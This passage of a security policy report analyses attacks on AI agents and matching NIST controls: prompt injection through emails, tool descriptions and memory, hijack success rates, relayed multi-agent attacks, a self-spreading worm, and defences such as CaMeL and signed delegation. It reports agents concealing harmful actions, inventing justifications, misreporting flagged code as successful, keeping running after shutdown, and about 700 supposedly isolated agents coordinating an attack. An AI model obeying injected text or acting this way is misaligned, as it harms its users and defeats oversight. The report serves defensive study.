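The fourth step makes the attack hard to discover. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar scenario in which a fake marketing email tells a mail assistant to mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The user sees an ordinary summary and misses the deadline. A log of the tool requests would reveal the change, but the paper notes that such logs are often too long and complex for people to inspect.

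An agent with access to email and files can do other kinds of harm. In one test in NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), the attacker injects instructions for an agent to email the user's five largest files to a stranger, delete the originals and the sent email, and then send the user a ransom demand. An agent that complied would breach confidentiality and availability, and deleting the sent email would also falsify the record of what happened.

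### The confused deputy

David C's comparison with a confused deputy fits the office assistant, which used the officer's authority for a stranger. The programmer Norm Hardy named the problem in 1988, using the example of a compiler (a program that translates source code) on a shared computer. The compiler could write to a protected directory because it kept usage statistics there, but the directory also held the billing records. A user with no access to those records told the compiler to save its debugging output under the billing file's name, and the compiler overwrote them.

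The error occurred because the compiler used its own permission to write to a file the user had chosen. Programmers can fix this by making each request carry the permission of whoever made it, so the compiler can write only where the user could.

That fix is hard to apply to the office assistant. The assistant already acts with the officer's permissions, which allow her to send the file. To apply the stranger's permissions, the software would have to trace each request to the words in the prompt that led the model to make it, and a language model keeps no record of that. As with EchoLeak, an agency could meet AC-06 (Least Privilege) and still leak the file.

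### Poisoned tools, poisoned memory and excessive permissions

An agent chooses its tools by reading descriptions of them. Many agents find tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for models to discover and use outside tools and data. The descriptions go into the model's prompt, so whoever writes one can give the model instructions. For example, an attacker could write in a currency converter's description that the tool needs the text of the user's latest email. The converter would then collect private mail while returning correct exchange rates. A malicious description can do harm even if the agent never uses the tool, for instance by instructing the model to copy a certain address on every message it sends.

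An agency can read a tool's full description before approving it, but the provider of a remotely hosted tool may change the text afterward. The agency would be safer if it stored the approved description and blocked the tool whenever the current one differed. The moderate baseline already includes CM-07(05), which allows only approved software to run, and CM-03 (Configuration Change Control). An overlay would need to explain that a tool's description can count as part of the software.

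An attack can persist in an agent's memory. Some agents save notes, such as a user's contacts and preferences, and load them into later prompts. An attacker could send an email instructing the office assistant to remember that the finance team has a new address for invoices. The note would remain even if the officer deleted the email the same day. If she asked the assistant to forward an invoice a month later, the assistant would send it to the attacker, and a filter that checked only that day's mail would not detect the attack.

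The software could record where each note came from and refuse to save any note in a session where the model has read outside text. The assistant then could not save a supplier's new telephone number from an email unless the officer confirmed it. Staff who respond to a hijacking should also inspect the memory, because deleting the original email does not undo the attack.

The damage from any of these attacks depends on what the agent has permission to do. An assistant that only summarises mail does not need a tool that sends it. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post, warns that organisations have long struggled to keep people's access narrow and that agents will make this worse. An employee might be able to open 50,000 files but look at only ten a day, whereas an agent could search them all in one session. The post expresses particular concern about running an agent on a worker's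 computer under the worker's own account, which is convenient but gives the agent access to everything the worker can reach. A sandbox, such as a tightly controlled container, lets a local agent run commands while limiting what they can affect.

### How often do hijacks succeed?

NIST published its first hijacking tests in January 2025 through the US AI Safety Institute, which later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI used AgentDojo, a test framework from ETH Zurich with four simulated environments (Workspace, Travel, Slack and Banking). In each scenario, the agent works on a legitimate task and comes across text that directs it to a harmful one. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the harmful task. The agent ran on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the models most resistant to hijacking.

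The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model, using a random selection of the Workspace tasks, and tested them on tasks they had held back. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. Both tests used the same model, so the 11% rate was mostly due to outdated attacks. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, which suggests that an attacker does not need to know much about a target's workplace.

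NIST also repeatedly tried five attack tasks, ranging from sending a harmless email to stealing files and holding them for ransom. The average success rate rose from 57% on one attempt to 80% over 25. The tasks differed widely in how much harm they could do and how often they succeeded. The agent often ran a malicious script, which could give an attacker control of the computer. Stealing large amounts of data worked less often, but NIST warns against ignoring it because a single success would be serious.

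An attack that rarely works on a single attempt can still succeed through repetition. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). The attacker could make those attempts by sending one email to 100 employees with similar assistants. A single email to one employee might also be enough if it plants a poisoned note that the assistant loads in 100 later sessions.

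Real attempts are seldom independent, though, as the results for Opus 4.5 showed, and in about a fifth of NIST's cases all 25 attempts failed. Loading the same note into similar sessions would probably also give similar results. The 63% figure is useful as a warning about small percentages, but it is a poor forecast for any particular agent.

Newer agents resist attacks better, but the improvement depends on where they work. The table compares results from NIST's repeated test with figures reported by VentureBeat and The Decoder for three 2026 models. Because the tests used different attacks, only large differences between the results are meaningful.

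| Model | Setting | One attempt | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | NIST's five harmful tasks | 57% | 80% after 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with safeguards | not given | 57.1% after 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment | 0% | 0% after 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's general test | not given | 5.5% after 15 |
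| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general test | not given | 2.0% after 15 |

Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in one setting, but most attacks succeeded in another. An agency should therefore test an agent with the tools and interface its staff will use, because results for the model alone could greatly overstate or understate the risk.

The old attacks now rarely work on the best models. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) extended AgentDojo to systems in which one agent delegates work to others, and ran 949 attacks on each model. Without added defences, 36.1% of the attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1, 1.5% against Fable 5 and none against GPT-5.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that the zero may reflect the benchmark's attacks more than GPT-5.5's resistance, and NIST's experience with the 11% also suggests this.

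People who write new attacks can still hijack agents. In Gray Swan's competition, which Dziemian and colleagues analyse, 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models. They succeeded 8,648 times (3.2%) and hijacked every model at least once. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In most scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer concealed it. Successes rose roughly in line with attempts throughout the competition, so participants were not running out of effective attacks.

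The 0.5% figure includes every clumsy first attempt, which helps explain why it is far below the 4.7% for Opus 4.5 in Gray Swan's separate test with very strong attacks.

NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* adds that attacks developed against the more robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, but not the other way round. An attacker could therefore develop attacks against the most robust model available and reuse them elsewhere. More capable models were not reliably more resistant to attack.

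Unlike a stranger who emails a contracting officer, attackers in the competition could see the conversation up to the point of attack and knew exactly which action they had to cause. But they could not adapt to the agent's replies within a conversation. Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, not as an estimate of how often real attacks happen. Gray Swan repeated the competition several times up to August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), and a newer three-week contest offers prizes for attacks on production agents. That contest's results should be more useful to an agency choosing a product.

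### Who did what?

After a hijacking, investigators need to find out which agent acted and for whom. Suppose the agency's 400 assistants all log in through one service account. The file server's log records that this account opened the bid comparison at 9:14, but not which assistant made the request. The shared account also needs access to every file that any of the 400 employees might use, so a hijacked assistant can reach much more than its own user can.

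If the assistant logs in with the officer's password instead, it can reach only her files, but the log records her as the sender of the document. Kalyanasundaram argues in *Identity and Access Management for AI Agents* that organisations typically treat agents as human users, shared accounts or ordinary programs, and that none of these categories suits software that plans and delegates.

NIST began work on the problem in February 2026 with a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. In it, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) propose to apply existing identity standards to agents inside an organisation and leave agents from untrusted outside sources for later. The post *Back to the Future* draws on public comments on the paper, and a second post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), followed in October.

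NIST recommends giving each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, and binding them to the person or system that operates it. The log could then record that assistant 217, acting for the contracting officer, opened the bid comparison and sent it to an outside address. Investigators could shut off that assistant and leave the other 399 running.

The credentials should also expire quickly. Developers often give an agent an API key, a string of characters that a service accepts as permission to use it. Anyone who obtains the key can use it, often for everything the service offers. Developers also tend to leave keys in configuration files and logs. A token that expires after ten minutes is useless to someone who finds it in a log the next day. A protocol called Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession also requires the sender to prove that it holds a separate secret key, so a stolen token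 is not enough. Neither measure stops a hijacked agent, because the agent still holds valid credentials.

Delegated authorisation could stop this attack. OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard, lets a program act for a user within stated limits and without the user's password. For the morning's work, the officer's assistant might receive a token, valid for 15 minutes, that lets it read new mail, search one supplier folder and send messages only within the agency. An OAuth extension, Rich Authorization Requests, can express limits this detailed. With these limits, the attack would fail at the third step, or at the second if the bid comparison was in another folder.

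But somebody has to set those limits before the assistant reads the mail. Booth and colleagues ask how to establish least privilege for an agent whose required actions "might not be fully predictable". They also propose tracking where prompts and data come from, so that software can use the source to help decide whether to allow an action. This would address the confused deputy more directly than a better login, because the officer's assistant was correctly identified throughout the attack.

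The moderate baseline omits two controls that an overlay for agents should probably add. IA-09 (Service Identification and Authentication), which requires services to identify themselves before they communicate, is in none of the baselines. AU-10 (Non-repudiation), which requires evidence that a particular person or process took an action, is only in the high one. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reports that Doug Cossa, a US intelligence official, said in August that the government had no unified system across agencies for establishing an agent's identity.

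### Separating the plan from the data

CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, is designed on the assumption that injected text will sometimes fool a model, so it tries to keep that text away from decisions about tools. It uses two language models. The privileged model receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools, but never untrusted material such as emails or files, and writes a short program for the task. The quarantined model reads the untrusted material but has no tools. Ordinary software runs the program and passes results from one step to the next.

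Suppose the officer asks for a summary of the cleaning supplier's latest email to be sent to her colleague Omar. The privileged model writes a program that fetches the email, has the quarantined model summarise it and sends the result to Omar. The program is complete before either model reads the email. If the email contains a request for the bid comparison, the quarantined model might write something odd, but it cannot search for the file or add a recipient, so the worst result is that Omar gets a bad summary.

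This separation fixes which actions can run and in what order, but *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) explains that an attacker can still influence the details of an action or the choice between steps already in the plan. If the plan forwards urgent messages to the director, an attacker can get a message forwarded by making it sound urgent. If the plan sends a file to whatever address an email contains, an attacker who writes the email can choose where the file goes. CaMeL therefore also labels each piece of data with its source and permitted readers, and checks those labels against security policies before each tool call. The nearest SP 800-53 control is AC-16 (Security and Privacy Attributes), which is in none of the baselines.

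Labels work less well for an agent that uses a graphical interface. A policy can block a request to send a message to a stranger, but the software can't apply that policy to a click without first identifying what is under the pointer.

*SecureClaw* (2026) compares CaMeL with two other defences on AgentDojo. Progent checks each tool request against rules about what the agent may do. SecureClaw, the paper's own system, lets the model see each result before it chooses the next step, as an ordinary agent does.

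| Defence | Successful attacks (of 629) | Tasks completed under attack (of 629) | Tasks completed with no attack (of 97) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | 0 (0%) | 195 (31.0%) | 29 (29.9%) |
| SecureClaw | 4 (0.6%) | 356 (56.6%) | 59 (60.8%) |
| Progent | 24 (3.8%) | 337 (53.6%) | 59 (60.8%) |

On these figures, CaMeL stopped four more attacks than SecureClaw and completed about half as many ordinary tasks. SecureClaw's developers had to adapt CaMeL's code to run the comparison, and they had an interest in the outcome, so the gap in usefulness could be smaller in practice. The gap in security could be larger against newly written attacks, because CaMeL relies less on a model's ability to recognise them.

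Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL reduced task completion less with stronger models. They protected every agent in their multi-agent systems with CaMeL but set no security policies, so the results measure only the effect of separating plan from data. On a benchmark of industrial tasks, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. On their extended version of AgentDojo, it cut the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. Nearly all of that improvement came from GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, since the two strongest models had resisted almost every attack without CaMeL. An agency using either of those two would give up some task completion mainly as a precaution against attacks that the benchmark doesn't contain.

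Much of the difficulty arises because the privileged model has to write code that handles a tool's output before it has seen any. Peters-Gill and colleagues therefore had to add a description of the output format to every tool. Some requests cannot work at all in this form. When the officer asks the assistant to handle anything routine in her mail, for example, the tasks depend on the contents of the emails. CaMeL would block the stranger's attack, but the officer would have to give more specific instructions.

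CaMeL's protection also has gaps. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports holes in CaMeL's defences and finds that some kinds of task require weaker protection. *CaMeLoT* (2026) points out that CaMeL's policies apply to one step at a time, so they cannot easily express a requirement about a whole session, such as that an agent must eventually withdraw any temporary file access it has granted.

### Denying the dangerous combination

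A simpler design uses software to withhold at least one of the three abilities the data theft depends on, so the theft fails however persuasive the email is. The stranger can steal the bid comparison by email only if the assistant can read private data, takes in text from outsiders and can communicate with the outside. Simon Willison, the programmer who proposed the two-model pattern behind CaMeL, calls this combination the "lethal trifecta".

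| Ability withheld | Effect on the attack | What the officer gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Private data | The assistant has nothing confidential to send | Help that draws on her own files and mail |
| Text from outsiders | The stranger's email never reaches the model | Help with suppliers' messages and the web |
| Outside communication | The document stays inside the agency | Automatic replies to suppliers |

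A mailbox contains both private messages and text from strangers, so the practical choice is usually to prevent a mail assistant from communicating with outsiders. The assistant could still draft a reply for the officer to send. The restriction has to cover web requests, image links and calendar invitations as well as email, since EchoLeak used an image request. Ordinary software, rather than a rule in the prompt, must enforce the restriction under controls such as AC-04 (Information Flow Enforcement) and SC-07 (Boundary Protection).

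An attack success rate is less informative for this design than for CaMeL. If the software has closed every route out, no wording of the email can open one, so the uncertainty is whether the agency has found all the routes. How much usefulness this design loses depends on the work. If 15 of every 100 requests in an agency's logs involve a message to an outsider, the officer and her colleagues would have to finish those 15 themselves. Software could reduce the loss by removing the sending tool only after the model has read something from outside.

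The design protects the secrecy of data better than its integrity. An assistant that cannot communicate with the outside can still delete files or mislead a colleague, and the attack that hid a deadline from its victim worked without sending anything to anyone.

### Asking a person first

Human approval can guard against these other harms. Before an action such as deleting a file, the software shows the user what it is about to do and waits for consent. NIST accepts that approval has a role but warns of "consent fatigue", in which people who see too many requests click "allow" to keep the work moving. Attackers already exploit the same habit by sending people repeated login prompts until they approve one.

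NIST gives no figures for how often people approve harmful requests, but a made-up example shows the trade-off. Suppose the assistant requests approval 60 times a day and the officer needs ten seconds to consider each request properly, or ten minutes a day in total. If she gets tired, reads only one request in ten and approves the rest unread, a hijacked request has a 90% chance of getting through. If the software required approval only for deletions and messages to new outside addresses, perhaps three times a day, she could read every request in half a minute, which would save time and catch more attacks.

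*Back to the Future* mentions "flight plans" as one way to reduce the number of approval requests. The user approves a planned set of actions once instead of approving each step. Such a plan resembles CaMeL's program and has a similar weakness, since nobody can approve a step in advance if it depends on an email that hasn't been read yet.

The approval screen also has to be trustworthy. Dziemian and colleagues note that a hijacked model may invent a plausible reason for its actions, so the ordinary software should display the actual recipient and attachment instead of the model's description of them. NIST adds that an agent's request for human input can be dangerous if it asks for a password or other sensitive information. In the office example, the officer would need to see the full outside address and the name of the bid comparison, with a note that she had never written to that address.

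## What threats appear only when several agents work together?

Some attacks depend on the links between agents. For example, a stranger could hijack one of an agency's office assistants with a malicious email, and that assistant could forward the instruction to others. If the stranger instead sent the email directly to 100 assistants and hijacked ten, each hijacking could have happened without the other assistants. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, defines a multi-agent system as one whose agents can affect what each other does or knows. They can do this through messages or a shared file.

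The difference affects which controls an agency should choose. Better mail filtering helps in both cases, but limiting how many colleagues an assistant can message helps only against forwarding. Many systems need both kinds of control. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (2026) examines 15 academic designs for trading with language models. Fourteen of them read news, so one false story could mislead many agents at once. Ten pass free text between agents, so one agent could relay an attack to the next.

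### How an instruction gains authority

NIST's expense reimbursement scenario can show how a relay works. Suppose an orchestrator, an agent that assigns work to others, directs three specialists. The extraction agent only reads receipts, the policy agent looks up the rules and approves or rejects expenses, and the payment agent can transfer money. An employee submits a hotel invoice without noticing hidden text claiming that finance has approved the payment and that the hotel has a new bank account.

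1. The extraction agent summarises the invoice as two nights for $480, approved by finance, payable to the new account.
2. The orchestrator passes the summary to the policy agent, which never sees the invoice. The amount is within the limit, and the policy agent treats the approval as something the extraction agent has established.
3. The orchestrator tells the payment agent that the claim has passed its checks.
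4. The payment agent sends $480 to the attacker.

The extraction agent could not make payments, and the payment agent never read outside text, so a reviewer who examined each agent alone would find its permissions sensible. The design also appears to satisfy AC-05 (Separation of Duties), a moderate-baseline control that keeps one person from both requesting and approving a payment. But the policy agent relied on the extraction agent's output, so the two duties were not independent. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) adds that when agents share one conversation history, a single injection reaches all of them and remains when the session resumes.

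Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, tested this kind of attack on the open-source frameworks AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT. In the main test, a user asked the system to look at a web page, which led the agents to a false error message and a program that would give an attacker control of the computer. They tested each combination of framework, model and wording ten times. On average, the systems ran the program in 45% to 64% of trials, depending on the set-up, and one combination ran it every time. Older injection attacks, which targeted a single agent's reasoning, succeeded at most 1% of the time.

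GPT-4o never ran the program when a user asked for it outright, yet systems built on GPT-4o ran it in 58% to 90% of the web tests. The false error message resembled the progress reports that an orchestrator uses to decide which agent to call next. In several CrewAI runs, the coding agent marked the program as malicious in a warning beside it but reported to the orchestrator that its step had succeeded. The orchestrator then ordered the program to run. An agent's warning is therefore of little use unless the software is built to stop in response.

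These models are long out of date. The strongest newer models resisted almost every attack in the multi-agent benchmark that Peters-Gill and colleagues used.

### When does an attack keep spreading?

Suppose each compromised agent messages five others, and each recipient obeys with probability 0.3. One compromised agent then compromises 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 others on average. Those compromise 2.25 more, which compromise about 3.4, and after ten rounds in a large network the total is about 170.

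Growth slows as more messages reach agents that are already compromised. In a network of 1,000 agents that pick recipients at random, once a third of the agents are compromised, each new victim compromises only one more on average (5 × 0.3 × 2/3 = 1). New compromises then decline, and the attack ends with about 580 agents compromised. The attack also has about a 32% chance of dying out early, which includes the roughly 17% chance (0.7⁵) that none of the first five recipients obeys.

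Whether an attack keeps spreading depends mainly on whether each compromised agent compromises, on average, more or fewer than one other agent. If the agency limits each agent to three recipients, the average falls to 0.9, and an attack that starts with one agent compromises about ten in total. Using models that better resist injection also lowers the average, but a limit is still needed. Agents that obey only one malicious message in 100 could still sustain an attack if each could message 200 others.

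In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) built a worm, an attack that copies itself from one victim to the next, and tested it on OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent with more than 40,000 active installations. In 2,250 trials with five models on isolated networks, the worm succeeded 63% of the time overall and 82% of the time when it arrived as an add-on from a community marketplace. It also spread through chains of up to five agents without further help from the attacker.

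The chains weakened mainly because models reworded the instructions as they passed them on. A fixed probability of 0.3 is therefore too pessimistic for text that each agent rewrites, but may be about right for a link, because every victim fetches the same original. OpenClaw's built-in sandbox stopped the worm completely. But in the public configurations Zhang and colleagues examined, nobody had switched on the controls that would have broken the cycle. An agency's easiest improvement may be to check that its existing isolation settings are on.

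### Impersonation and chains of delegation

Impersonation is a simpler attack than the one in the invoice example, where the summary really did come from the extraction agent. If the payment agent accepts any message labeled as coming from the policy agent, anyone who can write to their shared channel can order a payment.

Protocols for communication between agents can prevent this. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google introduced in 2025, lets agents find one another and delegate tasks. It relies on established web security, such as encrypted connections and OAuth tokens. Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security* reports that NIST is considering several existing standards for its project on agent identity, including OAuth, OpenID Connect and SPIFFE, which gives each running program a cryptographic identity.

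With such methods, the payment agent can confirm that the orchestrator sent a message, that nobody changed it on the way and that the orchestrator is allowed to contact the payment agent. The payment agent still cannot determine whether the invoice is genuine, what outside text influenced the message or whether a person authorised this payment.

The last of these gets harder to establish as the chain grows. Suppose a manager asks the orchestrator to pay the claims from one conference, and the orchestrator starts a separate agent for each claim. By the time a request reaches the payment agent, the log may show only that an agent with a valid login requested $480. Reid and colleagues warn that receiving agents tend to treat such a request as already approved. They recommend giving each agent in the chain less authority than the one before it, and checking that authority again at every sensitive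 action. They also describe agents that keep running after someone has shut down the orchestrator that started them. An order to stop should therefore reach every agent in the chain, and each agent's permissions should expire in case the order gets lost.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Human-Anchored Intent-Bound Delegation for AI Agents*, a response to NIST's concept paper on agent identity, proposes a signed record for each step of delegation. Each step can only narrow the permission, and the chain leads back to a person. In the expense system, the manager's permission might cover claims from one conference, up to $500 each, payable only to accounts already on file. The payment software would reject the attacker's account no matter how many agents had endorsed it.

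The foundation reports near-perfect resistance to injection on standard benchmarks, because an injected instruction cannot change what the person authorised. This does not prevent wrong payments that the permission allows. If a hotel charged $480 for a $380 stay and its account was on file, the payment would go through.

### Are network controls and authentication enough?

Some multi-agent weaknesses are ordinary security mistakes. *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team* (2026) examines systems in which agents carry out security tests. On a poorly separated network, a compromised worker agent could send commands to the orchestrator through its control interface, which required no login. Requiring a login would block this attack, as would network segmentation, which limits programs to the parts of the network they need.

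Wu, Ying and colleagues looked for hidden links in 14 public deployments of agent-testing software (*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, 2026). In one deployment, two supposedly separate containers joined the same network by default and could pass data to each other. Switching off the receiving container's network stopped the transfer.

*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) provides the best experimental evidence for authentication. Paul and Nandy built a six-agent system for analysing financial documents and tested 14 types of attack on it, with 50 versions of each. One of their defences attached a cryptographic signature and a record of origin to every message between agents. The table shows the share of attacks that made an agent exceed its permitted role.

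| Route of the attack | Rules in the prompt only | With signed messages | With all four defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| User input | 19% | 19% | 3.8% |
| Documents and tool results | 43% | 43% | 4.6% |
| Messages between agents | 31% | 2.8% | 1.2% |
| Manipulation of the orchestrator | 28% | 18% | 3.4% |

The other three defences were filters at each agent's boundary, role-based limits on tools, and detection of unusual communication. Signatures almost eliminated attacks through messages but had no effect on the most successful kind, attacks through documents such as the hotel invoice.

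Even the fall to 2.8% calls for some caution. Paul and Nandy say an injected instruction cannot forge a signature, but one of their attacks begins with a compromised agent, which would normally sign its messages with a valid key. The defence may have worked because of the record of origin, or because the test attacks had no access to the keys. The test also used a fixed set of attacks and models from 2024.

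*Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (Safin, Zisad and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the attacker does have the key. The system had a supervisor, a researcher, a validator that reviewed each request, and an executor that could change an email database. It worked through 60 tasks, 24 of them unsafe. The experimenters replaced the validator with a compromised program that approved everything.

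Without defences, every unsafe action went ahead. With signed approvals and a separate policy check, none did, even though the validator remained compromised. The experimenters then gave the attacker the signing key and tested each defence alone. Signatures stopped none of the unsafe actions, and the policy check stopped all of them. Safin and colleagues conclude that a signature shows where an approval came from but not whether the action is permitted.

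The perfect score is partly due to the test's design. In most runs, the policy check used the same labels that the experimenters used for scoring, so it could not be wrong. A separately written list of permitted actions also stopped every unsafe action, but that list matched the labels on all 60 tasks. An agency's rules would have more exceptions, and its staff would have to keep the rules up to date.

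In a second attack in the same study, the experimenters put a false approval in a document that the researcher agent retrieved. No unsafe action went ahead, but the attack led the validator to reject 49% of legitimate tasks with the defences on. An extra agent that removed false approvals cut this to 7.4%. With that agent in place, however, the validator approved three of the 72 unsafe requests across the repeated trials, and only the policy check stopped them. An attacker who cannot cause a fraudulent payment might still delay genuine ones.

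On this evidence, authentication and segmentation are necessary but not enough. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) reports that an attacker does not need access to the channels between agents, because the first compromised agent relays the attack through its normal interface. Encrypting and signing messages between agents would not stop the attack, because the hostile message would be encrypted and signed like any other.

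The most convincing defence is to have software that does not rely on the agents' reports check a consequential action just before it happens. For expenses, the software could compare the bank account to be paid with the one on file. AC-03 (Access Enforcement), which is in every baseline, can accommodate such a check, so ordinary security controls partly address the threat. The overlay would need to explain that a valid login from another agent is not enough to authorise a payment.

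### Errors that compound

Mistakes can spread between agents by the same routes as attacks. If four agents in a row each handle 95% of claims correctly, and none catches another's errors, the system gets about 81% right (0.95⁴). Adding a reviewing agent should raise this figure, but perhaps not by much. Reid and colleagues cite a study of a planner, an executor and a critic in which a flawed initial plan was the best predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected few of the errors they received.

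Voting has a similar problem. Suppose three agents each misjudge 10% of claims and the majority decides. The majority is wrong 2.8% of the time if their errors are independent, but 10% of the time if all three run on the same model and make the same mistakes. Using different models helps less than expected, since a study of more than 350 models found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

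In the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents share files and a group chat, one model invented a contact list of 93 people. Another created an empty file with the list's name, which other agents took as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days looking for the list, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist.

Reid and colleagues recommend structured handoffs, in which agents exchange fixed fields instead of free text. In the expense system, the extraction agent might pass on only a claim number, a date, an amount and a currency. This reduces misunderstandings. It also hampers the attack, because there is no field for "approved by finance". SI-10 (Information Input Validation) could enforce the format. A false amount would still pass, so somebody has to compare a sample of claims with the original receipts.

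### Coordination no one planned

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and together achieved things that none could have achieved alone. About 700 of them took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

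Wu and colleagues suggest that an unsafe plan may gain participants because an agent that would rarely start one may readily continue it. They tested four set-ups on 20 scenarios. The agents took harmful actions 0% to 5% of the time on normal tasks, and 40% to 95% of the time when they inherited another agent's unfinished unsafe work. The rates for inherited work were 5 to 45 percentage points higher than when someone asked for the same harm directly.

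The researchers modified a model to produce the unsafe work and inserted that work themselves, so the experiment doesn't demonstrate an outbreak that starts and spreads on its own. It does suggest that an agency should test agents on work they inherit as well as on normal tasks, because these agents would have looked almost harmless if tested only on normal tasks.

The moderate baseline has a control for unintended channels, SC-04 (Information in Shared System Resources), which requires an organisation to prevent unauthorised transfers of information through resources that several users or programs share. Administrators usually think of memory and disk space when they apply it. An overlay should extend it to folders, caches and any other place where one agent can leave text that another will read.

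### Should one volume cover both kinds of agent system?

NIST plans to treat single-agent and multi-agent systems as two use cases in one volume, IR 8605D. Its definitions of the two are nearly identical, except that multiple agents work "in concert" and coordinate their actions. NIST, NSA and CISA instead use a single definition of an agent system, which may contain several sub-agents.

There is good evidence for covering single-agent and multi-agent systems in one volume. Most of the attacks here begin by hijacking one agent, and sandboxes, limited tools and checks before an action are useful however many agents there are. Qiao, Cabilangan and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems*, set out to test both kinds of system and mostly found weaknesses in single agents. The two kinds are also hard to separate in commercial products. Reid and colleagues consulted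 companies in mid-2026 and found that few had deliberately connected agents, but that commercial coding assistants already start worker agents for parts of a job. The coding assistant in NIST's single-agent use case could therefore be a multi-agent system in practice.

Separate use cases for single-agent and multi-agent systems still make sense because testing agents individually misses failures that arise when they interact, as Triedman and colleagues' results show. A multi-agent system needs tests of the whole system, rules for delegation and limits on how many other agents each agent can contact. NIST could mark the attacks in its new index of attacks on agents that require more than one agent.

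Deciding which systems count as multi-agent is harder. OpenAI's agents had separate tasks and were not supposed to work together, so an agency with a similar set-up would probably have applied only the single-agent guidance. A better test would be whether one agent's output can reach another, whatever the owner intended. By that test, 400 personal assistants that read and write the same calendar would need some of the multi-agent controls.

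## How are models and the tools that build them attacked?

Attackers can also target an AI system before it is in use, while developers are still training the model or writing the software around it. NIST plans to cover this stage in its overlay for AI developers by matching SP 800-53 controls to the artifacts in SP 800-218A. That guide, *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024), lists the files and data that need protection. An agency that never trains a model from scratch is still exposed to these attacks if it fine-tunes a downloaded model on its own documents or if its programmers use a coding assistant.

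### From collected data to a released model

The table follows a model through development, with examples of what an attacker could steal or alter at each step.

| Step | Artifacts | Theft | Alteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | Training documents and labels | Non-public records | Planted documents that teach a backdoor |
| Training | Code, pipeline and configuration | Training methods, or passwords left in files | Settings or code that change what the model learns |
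| Fine-tuning and alignment | Example conversations and reward model | Staff or customer conversations | Scores that reward bad answers |
| Testing | Test data and results | Questions that a developer could train on to cheat | Easier tests that let a bad model pass |
| Release | Weights, configuration and documentation | The finished model | A different model under the same name |

A reward model is a second model that scores answers during training, so that the main model learns to give answers with high scores. An attacker who changed it could train the main model to behave badly without altering the training documents. Booth and colleagues therefore recommend storing reward models separately from other models and data, and giving staff only indirect access to weights. For example, a programmer could query a service that runs the model but could not open or copy the file containing its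 weights.

Tracking these artifacts is harder than tracking ordinary code. A programmer can usually rebuild a program from its source, but a model's final weights exist only after training, and recording everything that shaped them is difficult. Booth and colleagues ask organisations to document the parts that their secure development practices do not cover. Their guide also leaves out deployment and operation, so controls mapped from it alone would not protect the copy of the weights on the server that answers requests.

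### Theft of the weights

Model weights are expensive to produce and easy to copy. A trillion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter takes up two terabytes, so an insider could carry it out of the building on a portable drive. In 2024, the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). An employee who can open a file of weights could steal and share it in the same way.

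An intruder would have to send the file out over the network, which a limit on outgoing data can slow down. Suppose a service gives a million answers a day averaging two kilobytes each, or about two gigabytes in total. If the network blocks anything above four gigabytes a day, a thief can use the remaining two and needs 1,000 days to remove the two-terabyte file. Compressing the file to a sixteenth of its size would cut this to 63 days. The limit gives the owner more time to notice the theft but does not prevent it. SC-07(10), Prevent Exfiltration, could specify the limit.

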